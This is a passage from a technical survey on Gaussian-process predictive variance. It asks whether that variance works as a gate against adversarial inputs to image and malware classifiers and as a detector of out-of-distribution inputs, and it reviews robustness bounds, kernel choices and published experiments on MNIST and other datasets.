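| Task | Ordinary inputs | Every feature changed by 0.1 | Every feature changed by 0.4 | A few features changed | Small change in Euclidean distance |
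|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8.1 | 44.6 | 100 | 96.6 | 0 |
| 1 against 9 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 100 | 29.8 | 0 |
| 3 against 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malware | 11.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The rule detects large changes on two of the tasks. With smaller changes to the digits 1 and 9, it rejects altered and ordinary images equally often. On the malware data, it rejects 11% of ordinary files and none of the altered ones, so altering a file makes it more likely to pass.

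Some of the altered inputs that pass are harmless because the classifier still gets them right. With every malware feature changed by 0.4, the GP classified 95% of the files correctly. But when the attack changed only a few features, the GP got about a third of the files wrong and the rule rejected none of them. On 1 against 9, the attack in the last column caused the GP to misclassify 43% of images, and the rule again rejected none.

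The failure on 3 against 8 may have occurred because the variance was already near its maximum for ordinary digits. With a distance-based kernel, an input far from all the training data has a mean near zero and the full prior variance. According to the paper's text, the latent means of ordinary 3s and 8s had an average size of only about $10^{-8}$ (a caption calls the same numbers variances). If they are means, changing a digit could hardly raise its variance. The sign of the mean was still right for 94% of digits, so high accuracy did not rule out this problem. Comparing the variance at ordinary test inputs with the prior variance would reveal it.

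It is also hard to attribute the successes to the variance alone, because the rule uses the mean to reject inputs too. Grosse and colleagues suspect that the attack in the last column goes undetected because it minimises the same Euclidean distance that the kernel uses. They did not test other kernels, but a ReLU kernel would probably have the same problem. For inputs scaled to length 1, the ReLU kernel depends only on $c$, the cosine of the angle between two inputs. The squared distance between them is $2-2c$, so the kernel is also a function of Euclidean distance.

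### Why safety at each point is not enough

A variance gate looks at one input, whereas an attacker can choose among all the inputs within reach. Cardelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten inputs. At each of them, the function stays below a danger level with probability 0.85. If the ten values are independent, the probability that all of them stay below it is

$$0.85^{10} \approx 0.197.$$

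If the ten values were perfectly correlated, the probability would be 0.85. For Gaussian values with non-negative correlations, it lies between these two numbers. The safety of a region therefore depends on how the function values vary together, which the variances at the individual points do not measure.

Cardelli and colleagues define safety for a region $T$ around a test input $x_*$, for example all images that differ from $x_*$ by a limited amount. Let $f$ be the score of the correct class. They ask how likely the score is to drop by more than $\delta$ somewhere in the region:

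$$\phi = P\big(f(x_*) - f(x) > \delta \ \text{ for some } x \in T \,\big|\, \text{data}\big).$$

This measure ignores increases in the correct class's score because they are harmless. A second, stricter measure covers both increases and decreases in every class's score.

For a single $x$, the drop $f(x_*)-f(x)$ is Gaussian. Its mean is the drop in the predicted score, and its variance is

$$v(x_*) + v(x) - 2k_n(x_*,x),$$

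where $k_n$ is the posterior covariance. Take the kernel with one hidden layer and noise-free training inputs at 0° and 90°. The predictive variance at 45° is 0.134, and tilting that input out of the plane by 1° hardly changes it. Yet the variance of the difference between the two function values is only 0.0003, because the values are almost perfectly correlated. The function's level is uncertain there, but its change over a small step is not.

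The probability $\phi$ refers to a function drawn at random from the posterior. It therefore suits a system that uses one network behaving like a posterior draw better than one that predicts with the posterior mean, whose output at each input is fixed, so that an attack either changes it or does not.

### A bound on the largest drop

The region $T$ contains infinitely many inputs, and $\phi$ has no exact formula for general GPs. Cardelli and colleagues bound $\phi$ from above with two results from GP theory.

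The Borell-TIS inequality bounds the upper tail of the maximum of a zero-mean GP over a region. The probability that this maximum exceeds its expected value by more than $u$ is at most $e^{-u^2/(2\xi)}$, where $\xi$ is the largest variance at any point of the region. So even over infinitely many points, the maximum's deviation above its expected value satisfies the same tail bound as a single Gaussian with variance $\xi$. The other points in the region affect the bound only through the expected value of the maximum.

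Dudley's entropy integral bounds that expected value. Define the distance $d(x,x')$ between two inputs as the posterior standard deviation of $f(x)-f(x')$, and let $N(z)$ be the number of balls of radius $z$, in this distance, needed to cover $T$. The expected maximum is then at most

$$E = 12\int_0^{s/2}\sqrt{\ln N(z)}\;dz,$$

where $s$ is the largest distance between two inputs in the region. If the function hardly varies over $T$, a few balls cover it and $E$ is small.

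When $T$ is a box with $m$ dimensions and sides of length $D$, and $d$ is at most $K$ times the Euclidean distance, Cardelli and colleagues use

$$N(z) \le \left(1+\frac{\sqrt m\,K D}{z}\right)^m.$$

Let $M$ be the largest drop in the predicted mean over the region, and let $\xi$ be the largest variance of $f(x_*)-f(x)$. Putting the pieces together gives

$$\phi \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\delta - M - E)^2}{2\xi}\right) \qquad \text{if } \delta > M + E.$$

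There is no guarantee if $\delta$ is no larger than $M+E$. The distance $s$ cannot exceed $K\sqrt m\,D$, so the term in brackets is at least 3 throughout the integral. The covering bound above then makes $E$ at least $6s\sqrt{m\ln 3}$, which is about $6.3\,s\sqrt m$, or $31s$ for a patch of 25 pixels. A guarantee against a drop of 0.5 in the score therefore needs an $s$ below 0.016, even if the predicted mean does not drop. Once $\delta$ exceeds $M+E$, the bound falls quickly, reaching about 1% when $\delta$ is $3s$ above $M+E$.

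Cardelli and colleagues call their bounds tight. They compared the bounds with simulation on a regression problem with two input dimensions, 128 training points and a squared-exponential kernel. They drew 10,000 functions from the posterior and evaluated each on a grid of 2,025 points around a test input. The bounds were closer to the simulated probabilities at the origin, where the variance was low, than at a second input with a high variance. Simulation gives no guarantee, because a function's value can drop between grid points. For images, the grid would also need far too many points.

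The bound also depends on the scale of the kernel, which the accuracy does not determine. Cardelli and colleagues' main MNIST model has two hidden layers, a weight variance of 3.19 and no bias, which gives a prior variance of about 0.010 for inputs of length 1. A weight variance of 1.6 would give the same predictions with a prior variance of 0.0013, but $E$ would be 2.8 times smaller, so the guarantees would look much stronger. One should check the scale with the held-out likelihood before relying on such a certificate.

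### Bounding the ReLU kernel over a region

The bound requires the largest drop in the mean and the largest variance over the whole region. Trying many inputs would underestimate both, so Cardelli and colleagues instead enclose the kernel between straight lines.

For inputs of length 1, the ReLU kernel between $x$ and a training input $x_i$ depends on $x$ only through the dot product $x\cdot x_i$. If each pixel of $x$ varies within a fixed range, the dot product stays within an interval that is easy to compute. The kernel is a convex function of the dot product, so on this interval the chord between its endpoints lies above the kernel and the tangent at the midpoint lies below it.

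The posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, $\mu(x)=\sum_i a_i k(x,x_i)$. Replacing each kernel value with its linear lower bound where the weight $a_i$ is positive, and with its linear upper bound where it is negative, gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the mean in the box. The minimum of this function, found by setting each pixel to one end of its range, is a lower bound on the mean over the box.

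The lines fit well on short intervals. With one hidden layer and no bias, both lines stay within 0.0003 of the normalised kernel for correlations from 0.90 to 0.95. But each training example contributes its own error, multiplied by its weight, so 1,000 examples with weights of average size 1 could produce a total error of up to 0.3. Branch and bound cuts the box into smaller boxes, which shortens the intervals and tightens the limits. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of pixels, so Cardelli and colleagues let only the pixels in a small patch vary.

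To find the largest variance, they treat the kernel values as separate variables and use the straight lines to relate them to the pixels. This gives a convex quadratic problem that standard software can solve. The problem has one variable per pixel, one per training example and one additional variable.

The derivation assumes that every input has length 1, but changing pixels also changes the length of the image. If the code rescales the altered image, the dot product is no longer a linear function of the pixels, and the limits need a correction. Evaluating a few thousand random inputs in the box is a quick test of a new implementation, since any value outside the computed limits proves an error.

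### The MNIST study

Cardelli and colleagues trained GPs with ReLU kernels on MNIST digits, treating classification as regression on the labels. Accuracy on the full test set ranged from 77% with 100 training images to 95% with 2,000. They picked three test images at random and used SIFT, a standard method for finding salient points in images, to select up to five patches in each. An attacker may change only the pixels in one patch, each by at most 0.05 or 0.15.

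For changes of up to 0.05, most of the 14 patches had similar bounds on $\phi$. At 0.15, the bounds almost doubled for some patches and barely changed for others, and the ranking of the patches by bound changed. A patch that is relatively safe against small changes may therefore be among the most vulnerable to larger ones. A patch's bound also had no clear relation to the prominence SIFT assigned to it, so protecting the most conspicuous parts of an image would be a poor strategy.

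The experiment most relevant to a variance gate uses the normalised variance, the largest predictive variance in the region divided by the variance at the original image:

$$\frac{\max_{x\in T} v(x)}{v(x_*)}.$$

A value of 1 means that no change within the patch raises the variance above its original level. Cardelli and colleagues computed this ratio for the first patch of each image, with pixel changes of up to 0.15. They varied the training set from 100 to 2,000 images and the depth from one to ten hidden layers.

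The ratio rose consistently with the number of training images. The paper concludes that more data make the model more confident about natural images relative to artificial ones. This agrees with the quarter-circle example, where new data reduced the variance much more along the circle than away from it.

The ratio fell rapidly with depth and then plateaued. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that variance thresholds become less effective for more complex networks, and that this may explain why such defences have had mixed results in practice.

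The large-depth limit explains why the ratio falls with depth, since each ReLU layer makes inputs harder to tell apart, but it doesn't explain how fast the ratio falls. For the tilted input with training inputs at 0° and 90°, the ratio falls gradually, from 2.1 with one layer to 1.7 with two, 1.4 with five and 1.2 with ten.

The bias variance may account for part of the difference. When it is positive and the weight variance is below 2, such ratios settle at a value above 1, which would fit the plateau. Cardelli and colleagues do not state which settings they used at each depth, so the plots may combine the effects of depth and other settings. Repeating the study with fixed variances would separate these effects.

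The evidence also comes from only three images, with one patch in each. The normalised variance does not measure how well a defence works. Its numerator is the highest variance that a change can produce, but an attacker has no reason to choose that change. Evaluating a gate requires the variance at inputs the model gets wrong, which the study did not measure.

A gate also applies the same variance threshold to every image. Suppose that 99% of ordinary images have a variance below 0.10, and an attack triples the variance of one image from 0.02 to 0.06. Its normalised variance is at least 3, but the image still passes. An image that starts at 0.09 would be rejected after a rise of a fifth. The study is therefore good evidence that depth and data affect how the variance responds to small changes, but it cannot be used to estimate how many attacks a threshold would catch or to choose a depth.

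### Guarantees for classifiers

A bound on how far a score can drop does not directly establish whether the predicted class can change. According to Maeshima and Otsuka, Blaas and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with an algorithm that computes upper and lower limits on a GP classifier's output over a region. If the lower limit for the predicted class is above the decision threshold, no change within the region can alter the decision. This guarantee makes the variance gate unnecessary for that input and region, but it requires more computation than a single variance because the limits must hold for every input in the region.

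Maeshima and Otsuka wanted a bound that needs less computation. They consider two classes with targets 1 and −1 and noise-free regression. Take a training input $x_1$ with target 1 and its nearest neighbour $x_2$ from the other class, where the nearest neighbour is the one with the highest kernel value. An attacker changes $x_1$ into $x_*$. Trained on these two examples alone, the GP has the mean

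$$\mu = \frac{k(x_1,x_*) - k(x_2,x_*)}{k(x_1,x_1)-k(x_1,x_2)},$$

and a variance $\sigma^2$ that is at least as large as the variance with all the data. If the other training examples have a negligible effect on the mean and $\mu$ is positive, the probability of a negative score at $x_*$ is at most $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The theorem requires the same prior variance at every input, a condition that scaling the inputs satisfies.

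For example, let $x_1$ lie at 0°, $x_2$ at 90° and the altered input at 30°. The kernel with one hidden layer and a prior variance of 1 gives $\mu = 0.40$ and $\sigma = 0.32$, so the bound is 11%. With a kernel 100 times smaller, the bound would be practically zero.

Maeshima and Otsuka checked the bound on 500 images from each of ten ImageNet classes, using a Gaussian (squared-exponential) kernel. They tested only one direction of attack, moving each image a distance of 10 towards its nearest neighbour in another class, which was about 90 away on average. The bound exceeded the calculated probability for 99.0% to 99.99% of the images, depending on the kernel parameters.

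At one kernel width, raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 increased the average of the largest bounds from 0.21 to 0.39. Maeshima and Otsuka take such differences as a sign that the right kernel parameters can reduce the threat. Changing the scale can do so only because their classifier draws a random score from the predictive distribution. A classifier that uses the sign of the mean makes the same decisions at both scales, so it gains no protection from the change.

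The two-example argument also suits a ReLU kernel less well than a Gaussian kernel, which falls off quickly with distance and so gives distant training examples little influence. A ReLU kernel makes even orthogonal inputs positively correlated. As a result, many training examples influence the mean, and ignoring all but two may give the wrong answer. Maeshima and Otsuka leave other kernels to further study.

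### The dispute over Bayesian networks

Some researchers have argued that Bayesian networks resist attacks on their own and so don't need a detector. Carbone and colleagues claimed in 2020 that wide Bayesian networks resist gradient-based attacks, which use the slope of the model's output to choose how to change the input.

A GP shows how averaging over networks could have this effect. With noise-free training inputs again at 0° and 90°, both with a target of 1, tilting the test input at 45° out of the plane by 1° changes the predicted mean by about 0.0001. A single function drawn from the posterior typically changes by 0.017, more than 100 times as much. Individual functions slope in different directions outside the plane of the data, and these slopes cancel in the average. An attacker who follows the slope of the average prediction therefore finds no direction out of the plane to exploit.

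The protection in this example is limited. The slopes do not cancel inside the plane, so if the targets are 1 and −1, the mean at 45° changes by 0.027 per degree towards one class or the other. Larger steps out of the plane also change the mean. When both targets are 1, a 30° tilt lowers it from 1.15 to 1.04. A system that uses one network instead of the posterior average gets no cancellation.

In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) write that early hopes that Bayesian methods would be inherently robust have not held up, and cite successful attacks by Feng and colleagues (2024) and others. In their view, a Bayesian model offers more targets than an ordinary one, because attackers can aim at the whole predictive distribution as well as the prediction.

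The two positions can both be correct, since a result for an average over very wide networks may be true while finite networks with approximate inference are easy to attack. The attacks are the more relevant evidence for someone who deploys such a finite network. The dispute matters less for an exact GP, because one can compute the mean and its slope directly and, for small regions, bound how much the mean changes.

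Both 2025 papers propose modelling the attacker explicitly instead of relying on the model's uncertainty. Sabanayagam and colleagues do this for Bayesian linear regression, which has no hidden layer. If an attacker can move an input by a distance $\delta$, the prediction of a linear model with weights $\theta$ can shift by up to $\delta\|\theta\|$. The paper adds this amount to the size of every training error, which favours smaller weights, and reports that the resulting posterior is more robust than the ordinary one. Arce and colleagues describe the attacker by a probability distribution over altered inputs. They propose two defences that use this distribution, one during training and the other at prediction time to infer what the original input may have been. Both depend on a reasonable guess about the attacker's behaviour, which a variance gate does not need.

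### Testing a variance gate against attacks

Attackers can manipulate the uncertainty so that an input the model gets wrong has a low variance. Maeshima and Otsuka cite Carlini and Wagner's 2017 review of ten detection methods, none of which could withstand an attacker who knew the system. A high detection rate on attacks that weren't designed to evade the gate is therefore weak evidence of security. The test has to include people who know the model, the kernel and the threshold, and who try to get errors past the gate.

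The variance threshold should be set using ordinary inputs, as in the procedure for rejection rules, and stay fixed during the test. The most informative result is the share of attempted attacks that both cause a wrong prediction and go unflagged.

Reporting the worst result over all attacks is also better than reporting the average. In the table of rejection rates, the average for the four attacks on the digits 1 and 9 is 35%, but an attacker would use the one that the rule never rejects. Comparing attacks with random changes of the same size is also useful. If the variance rises as much for random changes as for attacks, the gate responds to the amount of change, and an attack that needs less change will probably pass.

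Even if testers find no way past the gate, a more skilled attacker may find one. Only a bound over a region of inputs rules out every attack in that region, and it guarantees nothing outside it. For example, a certificate for pixel changes of up to 0.15 in one patch does not cover a change of 0.2, or changes of up to 0.15 in two patches.

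## Using the variance to flag out-of-distribution inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the source of the training data would produce rarely or never, such as a photograph of a shoe sent to a digit classifier. A new camera or a new group of users can produce such inputs by accident. A variance gate catches them only if the predictive variance is low near the training data and high elsewhere. A ReLU kernel does not guarantee this, because the variance also depends on the input vector's length and direction.

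### Scaling an input up or down

Suppose the bias variance is zero, and multiply a test input by a positive number $\alpha$. The output of every hidden unit is then $\alpha$ times as large, so

$$k(\alpha x_*,x_i) = \alpha\,k(x_*,x_i), \qquad k(\alpha x_*,\alpha x_*) = \alpha^2\,k(x_*,x_*).$$

The kernel matrix of the training inputs stays the same, and the GP formulas give

$$\mu(\alpha x_*) = \alpha\,\mu(x_*), \qquad v(\alpha x_*) = \alpha^2\,v(x_*).$$

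Every function from this prior is linear along each ray from the origin, so one noise-free observation determines the function along its whole ray. If a training input is scaled up tenfold, the model predicts ten times its label, still with zero variance. If the observation instead has a noise variance of 0.1, and the prior variance at the training input is 1, the posterior variance rises from 0.09 at that input to 9.1 at ten times the input. The standard deviation and the predicted mean both grow tenfold, so the uncertainty relative to the prediction doesn't change.

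Scaling an input down is just as harmful, because an out-of-distribution image can go unflagged merely because it is dark. Dimming an image to a tenth of its brightness reduces its predictive variance to a hundredth of the original, and an all-black image has zero variance because every function drawn from the prior is zero there.

Scaling all inputs to the same length removes both effects, but the variance then no longer depends on length. The system therefore needs a separate check on the original length, which takes little compute. It also needs a rule for the black image, which has no direction and cannot be rescaled.

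### Confidence far from the data

For a classifier, the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation matters more than the variance alone. Take a two-class model that uses the standard Gaussian distribution function to turn a latent value $f$ into a probability $\Phi(f)$. If $f$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average probability is $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$. Scaling the input changes it to

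$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\mu}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2\sigma^2}}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{as } \alpha\to\infty.$$

For $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the confidence rises from about 0.81 to about 0.98 as the input gets longer. The first tenfold increase in length multiplies the variance by 100 but also raises the confidence. A threshold on the variance would probably reject the longer input, while a threshold on the confidence would accept it.

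Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, describe the same behaviour in finite Bayesian networks with Gaussian weights. Far enough along any ray, a finite ReLU network is a linear function, so its mean grows like $\alpha$ and its variance like $\alpha^2$, and its confidence tends to a constant below 1. An ordinary trained network is worse because it has no variance to lower its confidence, which tends to 1 along almost any ray. Both are overconfident, since a model should give each of $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$ when the input is infinitely far from the training data.

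A positive bias variance helps, but it does not change these growth rates. The bias acts like an extra input coordinate with a fixed value. Scaling the input leaves that coordinate unchanged, so the direction of the extended input changes slightly, and a training input no longer determines the function along its ray.

With one hidden layer, weight and bias variances of 1, no noise, and a single training input of squared length $d$ with a target of 1, the mean at ten times that input is 3.4 and the variance is 28.8. Without a bias, the variance would be zero. The confidence is 0.84 at the training input. As the input is scaled up, the confidence rises slightly at first, falls to 0.73 at ten times the length, and tends to 0.67. The limit stays above one half because the data still partly determine the function's slope far out. More data determine that slope better, so confidence can increase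 even at inputs unlike any in the training data.

In a deep kernel with a weight variance below 2, the prior variance grows quadratically with the input's length, but with a small coefficient. With ten hidden layers, a weight variance of 1.6 and a bias variance of 0.1, a tenfold increase in length raises the prior variance from 0.63 to 17.6, a factor of 28 instead of the 100 that purely quadratic growth would give.

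### Distance-based kernels and density

The usual comparison is with the squared-exponential kernel, also called the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. Far from all the training data, the mean returns to zero and the variance to 1, so the confidence in the two-class model is one half, as it should be.

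D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, explain this through the density of the data. They write the predictive variance as

$$v(x_*) = 1 - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i), \qquad \beta(x_*) = (K+\sigma_\varepsilon^2I)^{-1}k_*.$$

The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian bump on every training input and adds them up. The variance is then roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs, which is the kind of quantity OOD detection requires.

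The analogy is loose even for the RBF kernel. The weights $\beta_i$ can be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning say they never are. With $\ell=1$ and noise-free training inputs at distances 1 and 2 from the test input, both on the same side, the farther one has a weight of −0.37, because the nearer one already accounts for most of what it could add. The variance also saturates near zero after a few close training examples, so a region with 1% of the data can have almost the same variance as one with 50%. The variance is therefore better at detecting the absence of data than at measuring their density.

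In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) give two reasons why the analogy with density estimation fails altogether for ReLU kernels: the prior variance is not constant, and the kernel values do not track the distance between inputs. Scaling all inputs to the same length fixes both problems, because it makes the prior variance constant and the kernel fall steadily with distance, but the kernel still does not fall to zero. After one hidden layer, orthogonal inputs have a correlation of 0.318, so each training example lowers the variance even at distant inputs, whereas in a density estimate with narrow bumps it affects only the estimate nearby.

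### The two-Gaussian experiment

D'Angelo and Henning tested the RBF and ReLU kernels on 20 training points drawn from two round clusters in the plane, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), with a variance of 0.5 in each direction. The noise variance was 0.02, and the ReLU kernel had two hidden layers and weight and bias variances of 1. With the RBF kernel, the standard deviation was low on the clusters and high elsewhere. With the ReLU kernel, the standard deviation did not follow the shape of the data, although the predicted means fitted the targets well.

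To see the size of the effect in a simplified case, we can replace each cluster with ten measurements at its centre and compare the remaining variance midway between the two clusters with that at a point off to the side.

| Input | ReLU prior variance | ReLU posterior variance | Share remaining, ReLU | Share remaining, RBF ($\ell=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), a cluster centre | 2.75 | 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
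| (0, 0), the midpoint | 1.75 | 0.24 | 14% | 99.9% |
| (2, −2), to the side | 2.75 | 0.72 | 26% | 100% |

The midpoint lies four standard deviations from either cluster, so the source would almost never produce it. Conditioning on the training data barely reduces the variance there under the RBF kernel, but reduces it by 86% under the ReLU kernel. Under the ReLU kernel, the midpoint also has a lower prior variance than the cluster centres because it lies at the origin.

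On a second dataset, 50 points on two concentric rings, D'Angelo and Henning found that the RBF kernel gave the high variance one would want in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings, but ReLU kernels did not. When they treated the two clusters as a classification problem and sampled the posterior of a finite ReLU network, the disagreement between the sampled networks was again low in places without data.

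### Digits and clothing

The comparison gives a different result in image space. D'Angelo and Henning split MNIST into five tasks of two digits each, such as 0 against 1, and trained on 1,000 images per task with targets of −1 and 1. They computed the predictive variance for test images of the same two digits, for the other eight digits, and for the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST.

For a ReLU kernel with one hidden layer, the highest variance among in-distribution digits was much higher than the lowest variance among clothing images. Searching planes through three images for the point with the lowest variance also produced an image that barely looked like a digit. Both findings show that an image with low variance is not necessarily in-distribution. But the first finding compares only the most extreme image from each set, and such extremes overlap for almost any imperfect detector.

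The averages are more informative. The table gives the AUROC of the predictive variance for both kinds of foreign image.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Erf, one hidden layer | 98.76% | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| RBF, $\ell=1$ | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, $\ell=5$ | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, $\ell=10$ | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |

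The ReLU kernel detects clothing better than any RBF kernel and detects unfamiliar digits about as well as the best of them. On digits, the differences between kernels are small compared with the variation between tasks, which has a standard deviation of about 0.06. These results do not support the paper's broad conclusion that ReLU kernels are unsuited to OOD detection. On raw images, the choice between these kernels seems to matter less than the kind of OOD input.

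That second factor matters a great deal. If the variances in each group were Gaussian with equal spread, a threshold that rejects 1% of ordinary images would catch about 91% of the clothing images (AUROC 0.995) but only about 26% of the unfamiliar digits (AUROC 0.884).

Some of the success on clothing could come from brightness. Clothes fill more of the image than thin pen strokes do, and the variance of an unscaled ReLU kernel grows with the squared length of the input. Brightness probably doesn't explain all of it, since the erf kernel did equally well and its prior variance levels off as inputs get longer. Repeating the test with all images scaled to the same length would show how much brightness contributes.

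The RBF kernel loses its advantage in high dimensions because no length scale suits all the images. For two images at a distance of 10, the correlation is $2\times10^{-22}$ at $\ell=1$, 0.14 at $\ell=5$ and 0.61 at $\ell=10$. A short length scale leaves many ordinary test digits at the full prior variance, since 1,000 training images cannot cover a space of 784 dimensions, while a long one also lowers the variance of foreign images. D'Angelo and Henning found that some foreign images were closer to a training digit, in Euclidean distance, than some ordinary test digits were, and no choice of $\ell$ can give those foreign images a higher variance than those test digits.

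### When good generalisation lowers the variance

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that a better prior can make the variance worse at detecting OOD inputs. For example, if a model allows only two functions, which differ at every input, a single noise-free observation identifies the right one. Bayesian inference has then worked perfectly, but the variance can't flag OOD inputs because it is zero everywhere, including at inputs unlike any in the training data.

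Their numerical example uses 35 noisy observations of a sine wave on the interval from 0 to 12.5. A GP with a periodic kernel had about half the test error of one with an RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029) and a higher log marginal likelihood (−23.5 against −27.6), so any standard model selection method would select it. But its variance repeats with the kernel's period, so an input of 100, far outside the data, has the same variance as an input of 5.75, in the middle of the data.

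Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the gate. If the function is periodic, the prediction at 100 is good, and rejecting it would be a mistake. If the period holds only within the observed range, the model is wrong at 100, but its variance there is still low. The ReLU kernel without a bias makes a similarly strong assumption, that doubling an input doubles the output. With both kernels, the variance measures the uncertainty that remains given the prior and the data, so a strong prior keeps it small.

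Not everyone accepts that the two aims conflict. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) notes the objection but reports that a detector based on a Bayesian network's epistemic uncertainty was about as sensitive as one based on a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to imitate its training data. This result shows that the method can work on a given problem, but it does not answer the argument about priors.

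*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) separates distributional uncertainty, which comes from a mismatch between training and test data, from the overall uncertainty of the prediction. Training raises only the distributional uncertainty on out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, so a high value does not have to mean that the prediction is uncertain. However, the method needs examples of OOD inputs, and GP regression has only one variance per input, with no second quantity to represent distributional uncertainty separately.

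### A different question, and more data

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) take the criticism further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels is right, whereas OOD detection is about whether the input came from outside the training distribution. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs have uncertain labels because they show several objects, and measures of label uncertainty separated these from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, photographs of striped textures were OOD but got the same confidence as ordinary images.

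The variance of GP regression avoids the first problem because it does not depend on the labels, so an image cannot be flagged as OOD merely because its label is ambiguous. The paper's second argument is a more serious objection to using the variance. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, so if it were the right measure, unlimited data would imply that no OOD inputs exist. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a Bayesian linear layer on the features of a trained network. As the training set grew, its OOD detection worsened until it nearly matched that of a network with no epistemic uncertainty.

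That experiment corresponds to $L=0$, where a finite number of weights determines the function everywhere. Kernels with ReLU layers behave differently. In the quarter-circle example, the variance at the input tilted out of the plane is still 0.219 with unlimited data in the plane, and D'Angelo and Henning also point out that the variance need not vanish outside the support of the data. For a nonlinear kernel, more data from one source can therefore widen the difference in variance between inputs from that source and inputs from outside it. The argument applies fully to last-layer methods, which are the ones most people can run on large datasets.

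Li and colleagues also give an example of the main weakness of kernels on pre-trained features. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Detecting the dogs by the distance between their features and the training features gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the training task had not required the network to learn what separates dogs from cats. Even for the largest network they tried, pre-trained on internet-scale data, a linear classifier trained on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution features had an AUROC below 0.95 on a difficult set. A nonlinear kernel might separate the two groups somewhat better.

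Even if the RBF variance equalled a constant minus the true density of in-distribution inputs, it would not be an optimal detector, because the best detector depends on where the out-of-distribution inputs come from, which nobody knows in advance. In an example from the same paper, in-distribution inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and out-of-distribution inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. Flagging low-density inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it treats −2 and 2 alike although 2 is far more likely to be out-of-distribution. Flagging large values gives 0.92.

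*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compares five Bayesian scores with four deterministic ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 5,000 training images or fewer, the Bayesian scores beat their deterministic counterparts. This fits the pattern Li and colleagues describe, since epistemic uncertainty is greatest when the training set is small.

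Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six classification methods on three synthetic datasets. All six were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the four based on deep learning consistently became less certain where training data were lacking. In those regions, the GP classifier's probabilities stayed near one half. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their datasets, but this is another case, like the modest fall in confidence on SVHN house numbers, where good calibration on ordinary data did not reveal a failure elsewhere.

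*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) studied finite Bayesian networks in regions of input space that the training data did not cover. Accuracy and uncertainty depended jointly on activation, width and depth. With the most exact inference method compared, ReLU networks predicted robustly in these regions, but that method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the networks got wider, so good predictions outside the data don't guarantee a good variance there.

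### Activations with distance-based kernels

One remedy is to choose an activation function whose infinite-width kernel behaves like the RBF kernel. The cosine does this. For two jointly Gaussian variables $z$ and $z'$, the product $\cos z\cos z'$ is half the sum of $\cos(z-z')$ and $\cos(z+z')$, and taking expectations gives a kernel with one hidden layer:

$$k(x,x') = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\Big(e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2} + e^{-2\sigma_b^2}\,e^{-\|x+x'\|^2/2\ell^2}\Big) + \sigma_b^2, \qquad \ell = \frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma_w}.$$

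The first term in the brackets is an RBF kernel with length scale $\ell$. The second is negligible for inputs of moderate length or when the bias variance is large. On the two-Gaussian data, D'Angelo and Henning found that the cosine kernel's variance looked just like the RBF kernel's.

Switching to cosine activations also brings in the RBF kernel's weakness on images. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, weight variances of 1, 10 and 100 correspond to length scales of 28, 8.9 and 2.8. As the variance increased, the AUROC for clothing fell from 0.993 to 0.988 and then 0.973, while the AUROC for the other digits stayed between 0.880 and 0.895. No setting detected clothing better than the ReLU kernel, so changing the activation gained almost nothing where it would matter most. Accuracy did not fall. The main drawback is that the variance now describes a cosine network, so it provides little information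 about a ReLU network already in use.

A second option is an RBF network, in which each hidden unit responds to inputs near its own random centre. Its kernel approaches the RBF kernel when the centres spread widely. If the centres are drawn from a Gaussian, few lie far from the origin, so the variance shrinks there, although detecting out-of-distribution inputs requires it to be high. A wider spread moves this region outwards but leaves fewer units near any given input. If the centres and the units' responses both have a width of 1, the kernel contains a factor of $3^{-d/2}$, which is about $10^{-187}$ for images with $d = 784$ pixels. Even in two dimensions, D'Angelo and Henning had to raise the weight variance to 200.

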